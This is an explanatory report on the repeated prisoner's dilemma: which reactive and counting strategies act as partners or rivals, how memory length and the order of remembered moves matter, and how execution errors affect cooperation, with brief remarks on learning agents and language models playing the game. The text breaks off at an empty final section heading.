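# Do learned agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas become partners, and does the order of remembered moves matter?

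## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what a strategy can remember

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Both do better when both cooperate than when both defect, yet each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Researchers use this repeated game as their main model of direct reciprocity, which is cooperation that rests on the prospect of meeting again.

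The game is about as old as game theory's idea of equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it one hundred times in early 1950 to find out whether people would learn to reach the outcome that theory predicted. The players did not settle on that outcome. Theorists have since worked out which strategies can keep cooperation stable between self-interested players, but this doesn't establish whether an agent that has to learn the game ever arrives at one of them. Much of the evidence on that question comes from computer simulation.

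### One round and many

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the "sucker's payoff" S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Researchers studying the repeated game usually also require 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation gives the pair a higher total payoff than taking turns exploiting each other.

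The donation game is the simplest case. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the co-player (the other player in the pair) a larger benefit b, and defecting does nothing. That makes R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. In most of their simulations Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, set b = 1 and c = 0.5, which gives these payoffs to the player:

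| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 0.5 | S = −0.5 |
| Player defects | T = 1 | P = 0 |

In a single round, a player gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 0 each instead of the 0.5 each they would get by both cooperating.

Repetition does not automatically lead to cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn cooperation in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperation can survive among players who reason this way only if the end is uncertain.

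After each round, another follows with probability δ, so the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Two players who both use tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move, each earn 0.5 per round, or an expected total of 0.5/(1 − δ). A player who switches to always defecting (ALLD) gets 1 in the first round and 0 from then on. Switching no longer earns more once δ reaches 0.5, which corresponds to an expected length of two rounds. In general, the threshold for δ is c/b.

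Much of the theory assumes infinitely many rounds, with no discounting of later ones, and defines a player's payoff as the average per round. The opening moves then usually don't affect the payoff. Payoffs in this report are averages of this kind unless the passage mentions δ.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. By the folk theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium when δ is high enough, provided that each player gets at least P. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. Equilibrium theory alone therefore cannot predict whether two agents will cooperate, and how they acquire their strategies must be part of the explanation.

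### What a player sees

A strategy is a rule that turns the history of the game into a next move. Unrestricted rules are too numerous to study, so most researchers limit how far back a rule can look and what it can look at. Take three rounds of play, with moves written oldest first. The player's own moves were CCD and the co-player's were CDC. (A tit-for-tat player would have produced exactly this: it cooperated, cooperated again, then answered the defection.) Three kinds of player with a memory of three rounds take in different amounts of it:

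| Kind of player | What it responds to | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-3 | Own CCD and co-player's CDC | 64 |
| Reactive-3 | Co-player's CDC | 8 |
| Counting, over 3 rounds | Two cooperations by the co-player | 4 |

A memory-n strategy can depend on both players' moves in the last n rounds. A reactive-n strategy depends only on the co-player's last n moves and can use their order. A counting strategy is a reactive-n strategy that uses only how many of those moves were cooperative. Each strategy assigns a probability of cooperating to every case it can distinguish, and a deterministic strategy uses only 0 and 1. Over three rounds, there are 16 deterministic counting strategies, 256 deterministic reactive strategies and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic memory strategies, which partly explains why researchers prefer the smaller classes.

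A strategy is order-sensitive if it can respond differently to two histories with the same number of cooperations. For example, a reactive-3 player might cooperate after DCC, where the defection is the oldest move, and defect after CCD, where it is the latest. A counting player must treat the two histories alike. A single remembered move has no order, so every reactive-1 strategy is a counting strategy. As a reactive-2 strategy, TFT is order-sensitive because it responds only to the latest move, cooperating after DC and defecting after CD. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after DD, is a counting strategy.

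Glynatsi and colleagues point out that counting a co-player's recent cooperative moves takes as much memory as tracking their order. Suppose the co-player's last three moves were CDC and the co-player now cooperates. The oldest C drops out of the window, leaving DCC, and the count stays at two. If the last three moves had been DCC, the same new cooperation would have pushed out a D and raised the count to three. A player who had stored only the count of two could not have known which update to make. Counting players therefore store the same sequence as other reactive players but ignore the order of the moves. If they cooperate less well, a smaller memory cannot be the reason.

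### Six named strategies

Six strategies come up often in this literature. The table gives the probability that each strategy cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. All except ALLD cooperate in the first round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the player defected | Both defected | Reactive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD (always defect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
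| ALLC (always cooperate) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| GTFT (generous tit-for-tat) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| WSLS (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| GRIM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

GTFT cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with a fixed probability. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* (Donahue, Hauser and colleagues, 2020) gives the classical value of this probability as 1 − c/b, which is 0.5 here.

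WSLS, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. GRIM cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Neither is reactive, as the third column of numbers shows. The co-player has just cooperated, as in the first column, but both strategies now defect because their own last move was a defection. GRIM remembers only one round, so its own defection in that round is its only record of an earlier defection, and that record is enough to keep it defecting.

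Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, count memory of one's own moves and of the co-player's moves separately. TFT then has memory (0, 1), ALLC and ALLD have (0, 0), and WSLS has (1, 1). Of the 16 deterministic memory-1 strategies, ten need both players' last moves. Only four are reactive, including ALLC and ALLD, which ignore both players' moves.

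### Nice strategies, partners and rivals

A strategy is nice if it is never the first to defect. Every strategy in the table except ALLD is nice, and two nice players always cooperate with each other.

Niceness alone does not protect a strategy from exploitation. A defector earns 1 per round against ALLC, twice what a cooperator would earn, so ALLC is not a Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy, however complicated, earns more against it than it earns against itself. ALLD is a Nash equilibrium, since nobody can earn more than 0 against a player who never gives anything.

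A partner is a nice strategy against which no co-player can earn more than by always cooperating, so full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. TFT and GRIM are partners at b = 1, c = 0.5. GTFT and WSLS are too, but only just, because a co-player who always defects against either of them earns exactly 0.5, the same as by cooperating. How forgiving a partner can be depends on the ratio c/b.

Subgame perfection is stricter than Nash equilibrium because it requires that no player have a reason to deviate after any history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. ALLD is the only strategy that meets this requirement when both players know the last round. When there is no known last round, TFT is a Nash equilibrium but is not subgame perfect. If one of two TFT players defects and both then carry on with TFT, they take turns defecting for ever and average (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 a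 round. The player whose turn it is to retaliate could cooperate instead and return the pair to 0.5 a round, so a payoff-maximiser would prefer not to carry out the threat.

WSLS fares better here. Donahue and colleagues proved that it is subgame perfect exactly when b is at least 2c. A WSLS player who defects once against another WSLS player gets b in that round and nothing in the next, when both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have given 2(b − c). At b = 1, c = 0.5, both totals equal 1, so the condition is only just met.

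A rival is a strategy that never earns less than its co-player in the long run, whoever the co-player is. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, list ALLD, TFT and GRIM (which they call Trigger) among the rivals. ALLC, GTFT and WSLS are not rivals, because each earns less than ALLD when playing against it. TFT and GRIM are both partners and rivals, but only if nobody makes a mistake in carrying out a move.

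### Two meanings of "unexploitable"

When ALLD plays GTFT at b = 1 and c = 0.5, GTFT always responds to a defection from the second round on, and it cooperates half the time. ALLD therefore receives a benefit of 1 in half the rounds and never incurs a cost, for an average of 0.5. GTFT loses 0.5 in half the rounds and receives nothing, for an average of −0.25.

Whether GTFT has been exploited depends on which payoffs are compared. If the co-player had cooperated throughout, GTFT would have cooperated too, and the co-player would have earned R, which is also 0.5. Defecting left the co-player's payoff unchanged and lowered the GTFT player's by 0.75 a round. So GTFT is unexploitable in the partner sense, because no co-player gains by defecting against it, but exploitable in the rival sense, because it can end up with less than its co-player.

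ALLD is the opposite case. It never earns less than its co-player, so it is unexploitable in the rival sense. But a co-player who cooperates with ALLD gets −0.5 and one who defects gets 0, so the co-player does better by defecting.

A researcher quoted in Harvard University's news release *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018) accepts that the other person may sometimes get more than a partner does, but says that anyone who takes advantage gets less than full cooperation would have brought. That is slightly too strong for GTFT at its classical setting, because the defector in the example breaks even. Published definitions of a partner differ on this point. Glynatsi and colleagues require only that defecting bring no gain, so GTFT qualifies. Murase and Baek's 2020 paper requires that a co-player whose defection pushes the partner below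 R also end up below R. To meet that definition, GTFT would have to forgive a little less than half the time. The looser definition is more convenient for comparing learners, but it allows a tie, which gives a co-player no positive reason to cooperate.

### How an agent comes by a strategy

Under these definitions, whether a strategy is a partner doesn't depend on how the agent acquired it. But agents that have to find their strategies are guided by different signals.

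One way to choose a strategy is to copy others who do well. In the model that Donahue and colleagues use, a player picks a role model from the population and adopts that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[−s(π′ − π)]), where π′ is the role model's payoff, π is the player's own, and s sets how much payoffs matter. At s = 2, if the role model earns 0.5 more, the player adopts the strategy about 73 per cent of the time. Occasionally, a player tries a random new strategy instead. Copying favours players who earn more than others, so in a very small population it can favour ALLD over GTFT even though the defector gained nothing by defecting. In a large population, GTFT players mostly meet each other, and their disadvantage nearly disappears.

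An agent can also adjust its own strategy to the payoffs it receives, without looking at anyone else's. Policy-gradient learners do this by shifting their probabilities of cooperating in whatever direction raises their expected payoff. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), self-interested agents learn this way over episodes of several rounds, with payoffs equal to those of the donation game plus a constant c. "Partner" in the title means the co-player, and under some of the rules, agents leave one co-player for another depending on how the last round went. Against GTFT, such a learner gets the same payoff from always defecting as from always cooperating, and it does not take the GTFT player's loss into account.

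Large language models mostly play the game with habits they acquired earlier, when their developers trained them on text and on tasks that have little to do with it. A model's response to a defection depends on that training and on the wording of the instructions. The training text may well have described tit-for-tat. Unless someone trains the model further on the game, it has never learned from the game's payoffs.

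These differences could matter more than how sophisticated the strategies are. García and van Veelen argue that in evolving populations, the level of cooperation depends more on how agents explore new strategies than on their cognitive sophistication. Their argument concerns mutation and selection, and how far it applies to agents that learn individually is an open question.

There are two questions for each kind of agent. The first is whether it reaches a partner strategy, and in particular a reactive one, which responds to the co-player's moves and ignores the agent's own. The second is whether cooperation that is stable and unexploitable, in either sense, requires the agent to remember the order of the co-player's moves or only their number. Specialists have already shifted on the second question. In the preprint of *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024), Glynatsi, Nowak and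 Hilbe drew attention to the sequence of moves necessary to benefit from a longer memory. In the published version, with Ethan Akin as an additional author, they wrote that timing "can be important".

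## Which reactive strategies are partners

A nice strategy is a partner only if no co-player can earn more than b − c against it. Nobody could check every co-player strategy, because a co-player might remember hundreds of rounds, randomise or look for patterns. For reactive strategies, Glynatsi and colleagues showed that checking a few repeating sequences of moves is enough. With one or two remembered rounds, the calculation takes only a few lines and gives an exact limit on how forgiving a partner can be.

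### Why a longer memory is no advantage

The first step is a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson. If one player's strategy depends only on the last n rounds, a co-player who remembers n rounds can get any payoff against it that a co-player with a longer memory can. This is because the first player reacts the same way to any two histories that end in the same n rounds. If the co-player behaves differently after those two histories, only the average of the two behaviours affects long-run payoffs, and a strategy that remembers only n rounds can reproduce that average by randomising.

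This depends on the game having no known last round. Lin, Tang and colleagues show that in finitely repeated games, the best response to a strategy with a fixed memory may require more than any fixed amount of memory. For example, the best response to tit-for-tat (TFT) over ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which a player can't do without knowing which round it is.

Discounting is less of a problem. In *Should I remember more than you?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2010) studied players who condition on a summary of the history. If a player can update the summary using only its old value and the latest round, the co-player always has a deterministic best reply that uses the same summary. In *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) extended this from best replies to all replies, for summaries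 of a limited number of past rounds. Against such a player, a co-player can replace any strategy with one that uses the same summary without changing either player's payoff.

### From all strategies to repeating sequences

A reactive-n player responds only to its co-player's last n moves. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that against such a player, the co-player can replace any strategy with one that depends only on the co-player's own last n moves, without changing either player's payoff. They call these strategies self-reactive.

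Suppose a win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player faces a reactive player who cooperates with probability 0.8 after the WSLS player cooperates and 0.4 after it defects. In the long run, the WSLS player cooperates after two-thirds of its own cooperations and three-sevenths of its own defections. If it were replaced by a player who ignores the reactive player's moves and cooperates with probability two-thirds after its own cooperation and three-sevenths after its own defection, all four outcomes of a round would occur exactly as often as before, so both payoffs would stay the same.

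The co-player doesn't need to randomise either. Glynatsi and colleagues write a self-reactive player's payoff as a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both linear in each cooperation probability. As one probability increases with the others fixed, the payoff rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, so either 0 or 1 does at least as well as any value in between. Applying this to each probability in turn shows that at least one best reply is deterministic, which leaves 16 strategies to test when n = 2 and 256 when n = 3.

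A deterministic player that looks only at its own last n moves must eventually repeat the same n moves, and from then on it cycles. So to check whether a reactive strategy is a partner, it is enough to see how well a co-player can do against it by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

In the donation game, all of these tests have the same form. Suppose a fraction d of the moves in the sequence are defections, and let A be the reactive player's average probability of cooperating while the sequence repeats. The co-player receives bA per round and pays c in a fraction 1 − d of the rounds. Its payoff is bA − (1 − d)c, and this is no more than b − c exactly when

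A ≤ 1 − d(c/b).

The more often the co-player defects, the less the reactive player can afford to cooperate.

### One and two rounds of memory

Write p(D) for the probability of cooperating after a defection, p(CD) for the probability after a cooperation followed by a defection, and so on. A nice reactive-1 strategy has p(C) = 1, which leaves only p(D) to settle. Against an always-defect (ALLD) co-player, d = 1 and A = p(D), so the strategy is a partner if

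p(D) ≤ 1 − c/b.

At b = 1 and c = 0.5, the limit on p(D) is 0.5, the value generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) uses. A co-player that strictly alternates between C and D gives the same condition. Each defection saves the co-player c but makes it lose the benefit b in the next round with probability 1 − p(D). The expected loss is at least c when p(D) is within the limit.

With two rounds of memory, alternation provides a separate test. The reactive player's memory switches between DC and CD. After DC, the co-player defects and expects to receive b·p(DC) at no cost. After CD, it cooperates and expects b·p(CD) − c. Over the two rounds, the total must not exceed 2(b − c). Adding the test against ALLD gives the full set of conditions:

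- p(CC) = 1
- the average of p(CD) and p(DC) is at most 1 − c/(2b)
- p(DD) is at most 1 − c/b

At b = 1 and c = 0.5, the last two limits are 0.75 and 0.5. Only the average of p(CD) and p(DC) matters, so a partner can forgive an old defection readily and a recent one rarely, or the other way round.

Tit-for-two-tats fails the alternation test because it defects only after DD, so p(CD) and p(DC) are both 1 and their average is too high. An alternating co-player receives the benefit every round and pays the cost every second round, so it averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 under full cooperation. The tit-for-two-tats player averages 0. The strategy fails for any choice of b and c, because b − c/2 is always more than b − c.

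TFT qualifies as a partner because its p(DC) of 1 and p(CD) of 0 average 0.5, and it never cooperates after DD. A co-player that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns only 0.25 against it.

### Three rounds and the five sequences

Two-round players can also encounter the loops CCD, CDD and CCDD, but these add no further conditions. For example, a co-player who repeats CCD earns one-third of the average payoff from full cooperation plus two-thirds of the average payoff from alternation, so repeating CCD earns more than full cooperation only if alternation does.

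Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, proved this observation for additive games. A game is additive if a player's payoff is the sum of an amount that depends only on its own move and another that depends only on the co-player's move. The donation game is additive, since a player's cost depends only on its own move and its benefit only on the co-player's. In such games, every reactive-n strategy has a best reply that uses only the replying player's own last n − 1 moves.

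The proof works by cutting loops. Suppose a loop passes through the same n − 1 moves at two points and continues differently from each. Cutting it at those points and rejoining the ends produces two shorter loops. In an additive game, the long loop's payoff is a weighted average of the shorter loops' payoffs, so one of them does at least as well as the original. Repeating the cut eventually gives a loop that needs only n − 1 moves of memory. For n = 3, this reduces the 256 strategies to 16.

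Those 16 strategies produce only six different loops. One is full cooperation, and the other five give the conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues already derived for reactive-3 partners. A partner must have p(CCC) = 1 and keep each average in the table within its limit.

| Repeated sequence | Probabilities to average | Limit | Limit at b = 1, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (ALLD) | p(DDD) | 1 − c/b | 1/2 |
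| CD | p(CDC), p(DCD) | 1 − c/(2b) | 3/4 |
| CCD | p(CCD), p(CDC), p(DCC) | 1 − c/(3b) | 5/6 |
| CDD | p(CDD), p(DCD), p(DDC) | 1 − 2c/(3b) | 2/3 |
| CCDD | p(CCD), p(CDD), p(DCC), p(DDC) | 1 − c/(2b) | 3/4 |

Glynatsi and colleagues stop at three rounds of memory because the conditions become unwieldy. The same method would work for longer memories. With four rounds, the cutting argument leaves 18 sequences to test.

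### Partners that only count

For counting strategies there is a simple rule for any length of memory. With k defections among the co-player's last n moves, a counting partner cooperates with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b),

and it always cooperates when k = 0. Over three rounds at b = 1 and c = 0.5, the most forgiving counting partner has these probabilities:

| Defections in the last three rounds | Probability of cooperating |
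|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 |

None of these limits can be looser. A co-player can test each one directly by repeating a block of n moves that contains k defections, which keeps the defection count at k forever.

The limits are also sufficient. Every defection stays in the counting player's memory for n rounds, so the co-player's overall defection rate, d, equals the average of k/n over the game. If the counting player stays within the limit for each k, its average probability of cooperating cannot exceed 1 − d(c/b), and the co-player's payoff cannot exceed b − c. This holds however the co-player chooses its moves, so counting partners are stable against every deviation, including strategies that are order-sensitive or have longer memories.

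This result is stronger than one from a test against only other counting strategies, which would understate how much a co-player can take from tit-for-two-tats. Alternation is the best reply to tit-for-two-tats, but a player that knew only the two-round counts could not alternate. It would have to cooperate after its own CD and defect after its own DC, and the counts are the same in both cases.

The general theorems about memory don't rule out such cases, because they apply only to summaries that a player can update from the old value and the latest round. LaPorte and colleagues point out that a count is not such a summary, since a player needs the stored sequence to update it.

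In the donation game, then, cooperation can be stable in equilibrium without attention to the order of moves. But this relies on randomising. For any k above 0, the limit for a counting partner is below 1, so a deterministic counting partner must defect whenever it remembers a defection. With two rounds of memory, the only such strategy is two-tits-for-tat, which defects twice after a single defection.

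Deterministic players have more partner strategies to choose from if they use the order of the co-player's moves. TFT is a partner, and so is a delayed version that copies the co-player's move from two rounds ago. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, 39 of the 256 deterministic reactive-3 strategies satisfy the conditions in the table of sequences, compared with one of the 16 deterministic counting strategies. A deterministic partner therefore needs to use order to forgive a defection it still remembers.

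Order also makes partners more common relative to strategies that keep mutual defection stable. Glynatsi and colleagues use the same method to find these stable defectors, and they compare how much of the strategy space each group occupies. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, the two groups are equally large with one round of memory. With two rounds, partners take up seven times as much space as stable defectors among reactive strategies, but only three times as much among counting strategies. In both classes, this ratio keeps growing with longer memory. This could matter for any learner that finds new strategies by trial and error, and the researchers' evolutionary simulations show a larger benefit from longer memory when players can use order.

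### When payoffs are not additive

In the donation game, defecting saves c whatever the co-player does in that round. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain can depend on the co-player's move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 in his computer tournaments. With those payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so a co-player can profit from timing its defections well.

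Even a strategy that remembers only one round must meet two conditions to be a partner. Its probability of cooperating after a defection, p(D), must be at most (R − P)/(T − P) against ALLD, which always defects, and at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) against a co-player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs, these limits are 1/2 and 1/3. A player who forgives 40 per cent of defections meets the first limit but not the second, so an alternating co-player earns 3.1 per round against it, more than the 3 from full cooperation.

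With two rounds of memory, the order of moves can decide whether a strategy is a partner at all. Take two strategies that both cooperate after CC and cooperate half the time after DD:

| | p(CD) | p(DC) | Co-player's payoff from repeating CCDD | Partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower to forgive a recent defection | 1/3 | 1 | 2.96 | Yes |
| Slower to forgive an older defection | 1 | 1/3 | 3.125 | No |

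Swapping p(CD) and p(DC) would change nothing in a donation game, but here the second strategy always cooperates when the co-player makes the second D of the sequence, so the co-player gets the temptation payoff twice in a row. The first strategy usually defects at that point.

Counting partners exist in this game too, but they have to be slightly less forgiving. If a counting player cooperates half the time after DD, it can cooperate at most 64 per cent of the time when it remembers one defection. The order-sensitive partner in the table averages 67 per cent across CD and DC. The difference is small, but it means that CD and DC are interchangeable only when payoffs are additive. With three rounds of memory, partners must satisfy 18 inequalities instead of five, and Glynatsi and colleagues give no simple rule for counting partners in the general game.

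### Equalizers, delayed punishment and errors

GTFT is as forgiving as the partner condition allows, so a co-player that defects saves c in that round and loses c, on average, in the next. The co-player therefore earns b − c whatever it does. Strategies that fix the co-player's payoff are called equalizers.

The punishment need not come at once. Glynatsi and colleagues construct delayed versions of GTFT that respond to the co-player's move from k rounds ago instead of its latest one. A GTFT player with a two-round delay always cooperates after CC and CD, and cooperates with probability 1 − c/b after DC and DD. The co-player still loses c for every c it saves, only later. The most forgiving counting partner spreads the same punishment evenly, since each defection lowers its probability of cooperating by c/(nb) in each of the next n rounds. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, the three patterns compare as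 follows for two rounds of memory:

| | p(CC) | p(CD) | p(DC) | p(DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTFT | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| GTFT with a two-round delay | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most forgiving counting partner | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

All three hold every co-player to 0.5 a round. With infinitely many undiscounted rounds, the timing of the punishment doesn't matter to the co-player. If later rounds counted for less, delaying the punishment would weaken it.

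Execution errors make equalizers more important. Without errors, two partners never have to carry out a punishment, so it costs them nothing to be stricter than necessary. With errors, some defections are accidents, and a partner has to be willing to punish them. Suppose each intended move turns into its opposite with probability ε. Against a reactive-1 player with p(C) = 1, an actual defection saves c and lowers the chance of receiving b in the next round by (1 − 2ε)(1 − p(D)). If the expected loss is more than c, the best reply is to cooperate after every history, even when the other player has just defected. A strategy that retaliates is then not a best reply to itself. If the expected loss is less than c, the best reply is to defect. For a cooperative equilibrium, the two must be equal, which gives

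p(D) = 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b].

With a 1 per cent error rate, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the range of partners shrinks from p(D) between 0 and 0.5 to a single strategy with p(D) of about 0.49. This strategy is GTFT with a small correction.

Glynatsi and colleagues find that almost all partners remain approximate equilibria when errors are very rare, meaning that the gain from deviating approaches zero as the error rate does. TFT is an exception. Two TFT players who make rare mistakes average 0.25 a round, and either could get nearly 0.5 by always cooperating. With longer memories and a fixed error rate, equalizers such as the delayed versions of GTFT can still sustain cooperation. Whether any other reactive strategies can do so is an open problem.

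### The full set of one-round equilibria

Partners are only one kind of equilibrium, and a learning agent could settle in another. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) identifies all the symmetric equilibria, where both players use the same strategy, among reactive-1 strategies in additive games with any finite number of actions.

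They sort the equilibria by the set of actions that two such players end up using with each other. A player must reply to any action in that set with one from the same set. The co-player must earn the same amount by repeating any one action in the set, and no more by repeating an action outside it. These checks are enough because, in an additive game, always playing some single action is a best reply to any reactive-1 strategy.

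For the ordinary donation game, the theorem gives three classes:

| Actions in use | Condition | At b = 1, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only C (partners) | p(C) = 1 and p(D) ≤ 1 − c/b | p(D) at most 0.5 |
| Only D | p(D) = 0 and p(C) ≤ c/b | p(C) at most 0.5 |
| Both C and D (equalizers) | p(C) − p(D) = c/b | A difference of 0.5 |

Without errors, two identical reactive-1 players in equilibrium either cooperate fully, defect fully or are equalizers, which leave each other indifferent. Two such learners that settle on cooperating 60 per cent of the time are either equalizers or not in equilibrium. Each class is only a line within the square of possible values for p(C) and p(D), so a strategy drawn at random has zero probability of lying exactly on one. Classifying learned strategies therefore requires some tolerance.

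In games with more actions, players have more ways to stop short of full cooperation. Lesigang and colleagues add a moderate action, M, which costs less than C and gives the co-player less. If C gives a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, and M gives a benefit of 2 at a cost of 0.5, a partner that always answers C with C may return an expected benefit of at most 2.5 after M and 2 after D. As in the two-action game, the benefit returned must fall by at least the cost the co-player saved. But two players can also be in equilibrium when both always choose M. Each then earns 1.5 a round, although both would earn 2 if they moved to C together.

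In simulations of populations that imitate successful players, equilibria based on M were the most common when the benefit of C was only slightly larger than that of M. As the benefit of C rose, partners replaced them. Equalizers stayed rare. The researchers also generated 100 equilibria of each class and exposed each to 100,000 random mutants. Mutants replaced equalizers most often. An equalizer gives every co-player the same payoff, so it does nothing to stop the spread of mutants that earn more against each other.

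## Can a partner also never earn less than its opponent?

A partner such as generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) can still earn less than a co-player who always defects (ALLD). To be unexploitable in both senses, a strategy has to be both a partner and a rival, which Murase and Baek call a friendly rival. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is a friendly rival as long as nobody makes mistakes. With execution errors, friendly rivals are much harder to find, and the order of the co-player's moves matters less than whether a player remembers its own moves.

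### Without errors, counting is enough

Suppose a player scores each of the co-player's last n moves, 1 for C and 0 for D, and cooperates with a probability equal to a weighted average of the scores, with fixed weights. If the weights are 0.7 on the latest move and 0.3 on the one before, the player cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.7 after DC, 0.3 after CD and 0 after DD (older move first).

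Each of the co-player's moves stays in the window for n rounds and receives each weight once. A cooperation therefore adds exactly 1 in total to the player's later probabilities of cooperating, and a defection adds nothing. In the long run, both players cooperate equally often. If they cooperate in a share x of the rounds, each earns bx − cx = (b − c)x, which is at most b − c, the payoff from full cooperation. The player therefore never earns less than its co-player. If it also opens with cooperation, it is never the first to defect, so the strategy is both a partner and a rival.

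The argument also works when payoffs are not additive. If two players cooperate equally often, each defects alone in the same number of rounds, so both get T and S equally often. Their payoffs are equal, and because 2R > T + S, neither can average more than R.

Putting all the weight on the latest move gives TFT. Equal weights give a counting strategy that cooperates with probability i/n when it remembers i cooperations in n moves, so a strategy doesn't need to use the order of moves. It doesn't need to randomise either, because a player can cooperate less than the weighted average after some histories and still be a rival. For example, two-tits-for-tat, which cooperates only after CC, is a deterministic counting strategy that is both a partner and a rival.

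These results agree with the conditions that Glynatsi and colleagues derived for counting partners. With k defections in memory, the equal-weights strategy cooperates with probability 1 − k/n, which is below their limit of 1 − (k/n)(c/b). After n defections it never cooperates, whereas at b = 1 and c = 0.5 the most forgiving counting partner still cooperates half the time. The equal-weights strategy must forgive less so that it never earns less than its opponent. Glynatsi and colleagues also prove a general form of the averaging step, known as Akin's lemma: a player's long-run cooperation rate is the same whether calculated from the next move or from the move k rounds ago.

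Rivals are easy to construct in this setting. Ueda (2022), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, studies a rule called imitate-if-better, which copies the co-player's last move only if the co-player earned more in that round. In the prisoner's dilemma this rule is GRIM, because a player who defects never earns less than its co-player in that round and so keeps defecting. Ueda proves that no opponent can beat the rule in a class of games that includes public goods games with many players.

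### With errors, reactive rivals cooperate at most half the time

Now suppose execution errors occur with a small probability ε. Let two reactive players both be rivals in the error-free game, and let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which they actually cooperate, errors included.

The first player responds only to the second player's actual moves. A co-player who never made mistakes could produce the same pattern of moves on purpose. Against that co-player, a rival must not cooperate more often than the co-player does, or it would earn less. So the first player intends to cooperate in at most a share x₂ of the rounds. Errors turn an intended rate z into an actual rate of (1 − ε)z + ε(1 − z), which equals (1 − 2ε)z + ε. This gives

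x₁ ≤ (1 − 2ε)x₂ + ε, and likewise x₂ ≤ (1 − 2ε)x₁ + ε.

Adding the two inequalities gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ (1 − 2ε)(x₁ + x₂) + 2ε, which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

Two copies of a reactive rival therefore cooperate at most half the time. At b = 1 and c = 0.5, their average payoff is at most 0.25 a round. The limit is the same for any error rate above zero and below one half, and it doesn't depend on the length of memory or the order of remembered moves.

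TFT and the other weighted-average strategies reach the limit exactly. Each defection causes, on average, one more defection by the other player, which causes another in turn, so the effect of a single accident lasts for the rest of the game. Accidental cooperations have the same lasting effect and are as likely as accidental defections, so the players end up cooperating half the time. Stricter reactive rivals do worse. For example, two copies of two-tits-for-tat hardly cooperate at all when errors are rare.

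Murase and Baek reached a matching result by computer in 2023. They searched for friendly rivals among deterministic strategies that remember up to three rounds of each player's moves, and required two copies to approach full cooperation as errors became rare. They found such strategies only when the two memory lengths added up to at least four, which rules out all deterministic reactive strategies with up to three rounds of memory. The inequalities extend the result to reactive strategies of any memory length, including those that randomise.

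The limit applies only to exact rivals, however, and a little generosity avoids it. Suppose two players always cooperate after the other cooperates and forgive one defection in ten. With a 1 per cent error rate, they cooperate in about 92 per cent of rounds. But each is slightly exploitable. An ALLD player would earn about 0.11 a round against either, and the forgiving player would average about −0.05.

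When players make errors, ALLD is the only memory-n strategy that never earns less on average than its opponent. At a 1 per cent error rate, an ALLD player cooperates by accident in 1 per cent of rounds. TFT returns those cooperations and adds accidents of its own, so it cooperates in almost 2 per cent of rounds and earns 0.015 a round less than the defector. Other strategies also fall behind because, against a defector who makes mistakes, every possible n-round history eventually occurs. A player who intends to cooperate after even one of them will cooperate more often than the defector. Murase and Baek therefore test for rivalry at an error rate of zero, which allows a player to fall behind by an amount that vanishes as errors become rare.

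### Correcting one's own mistake

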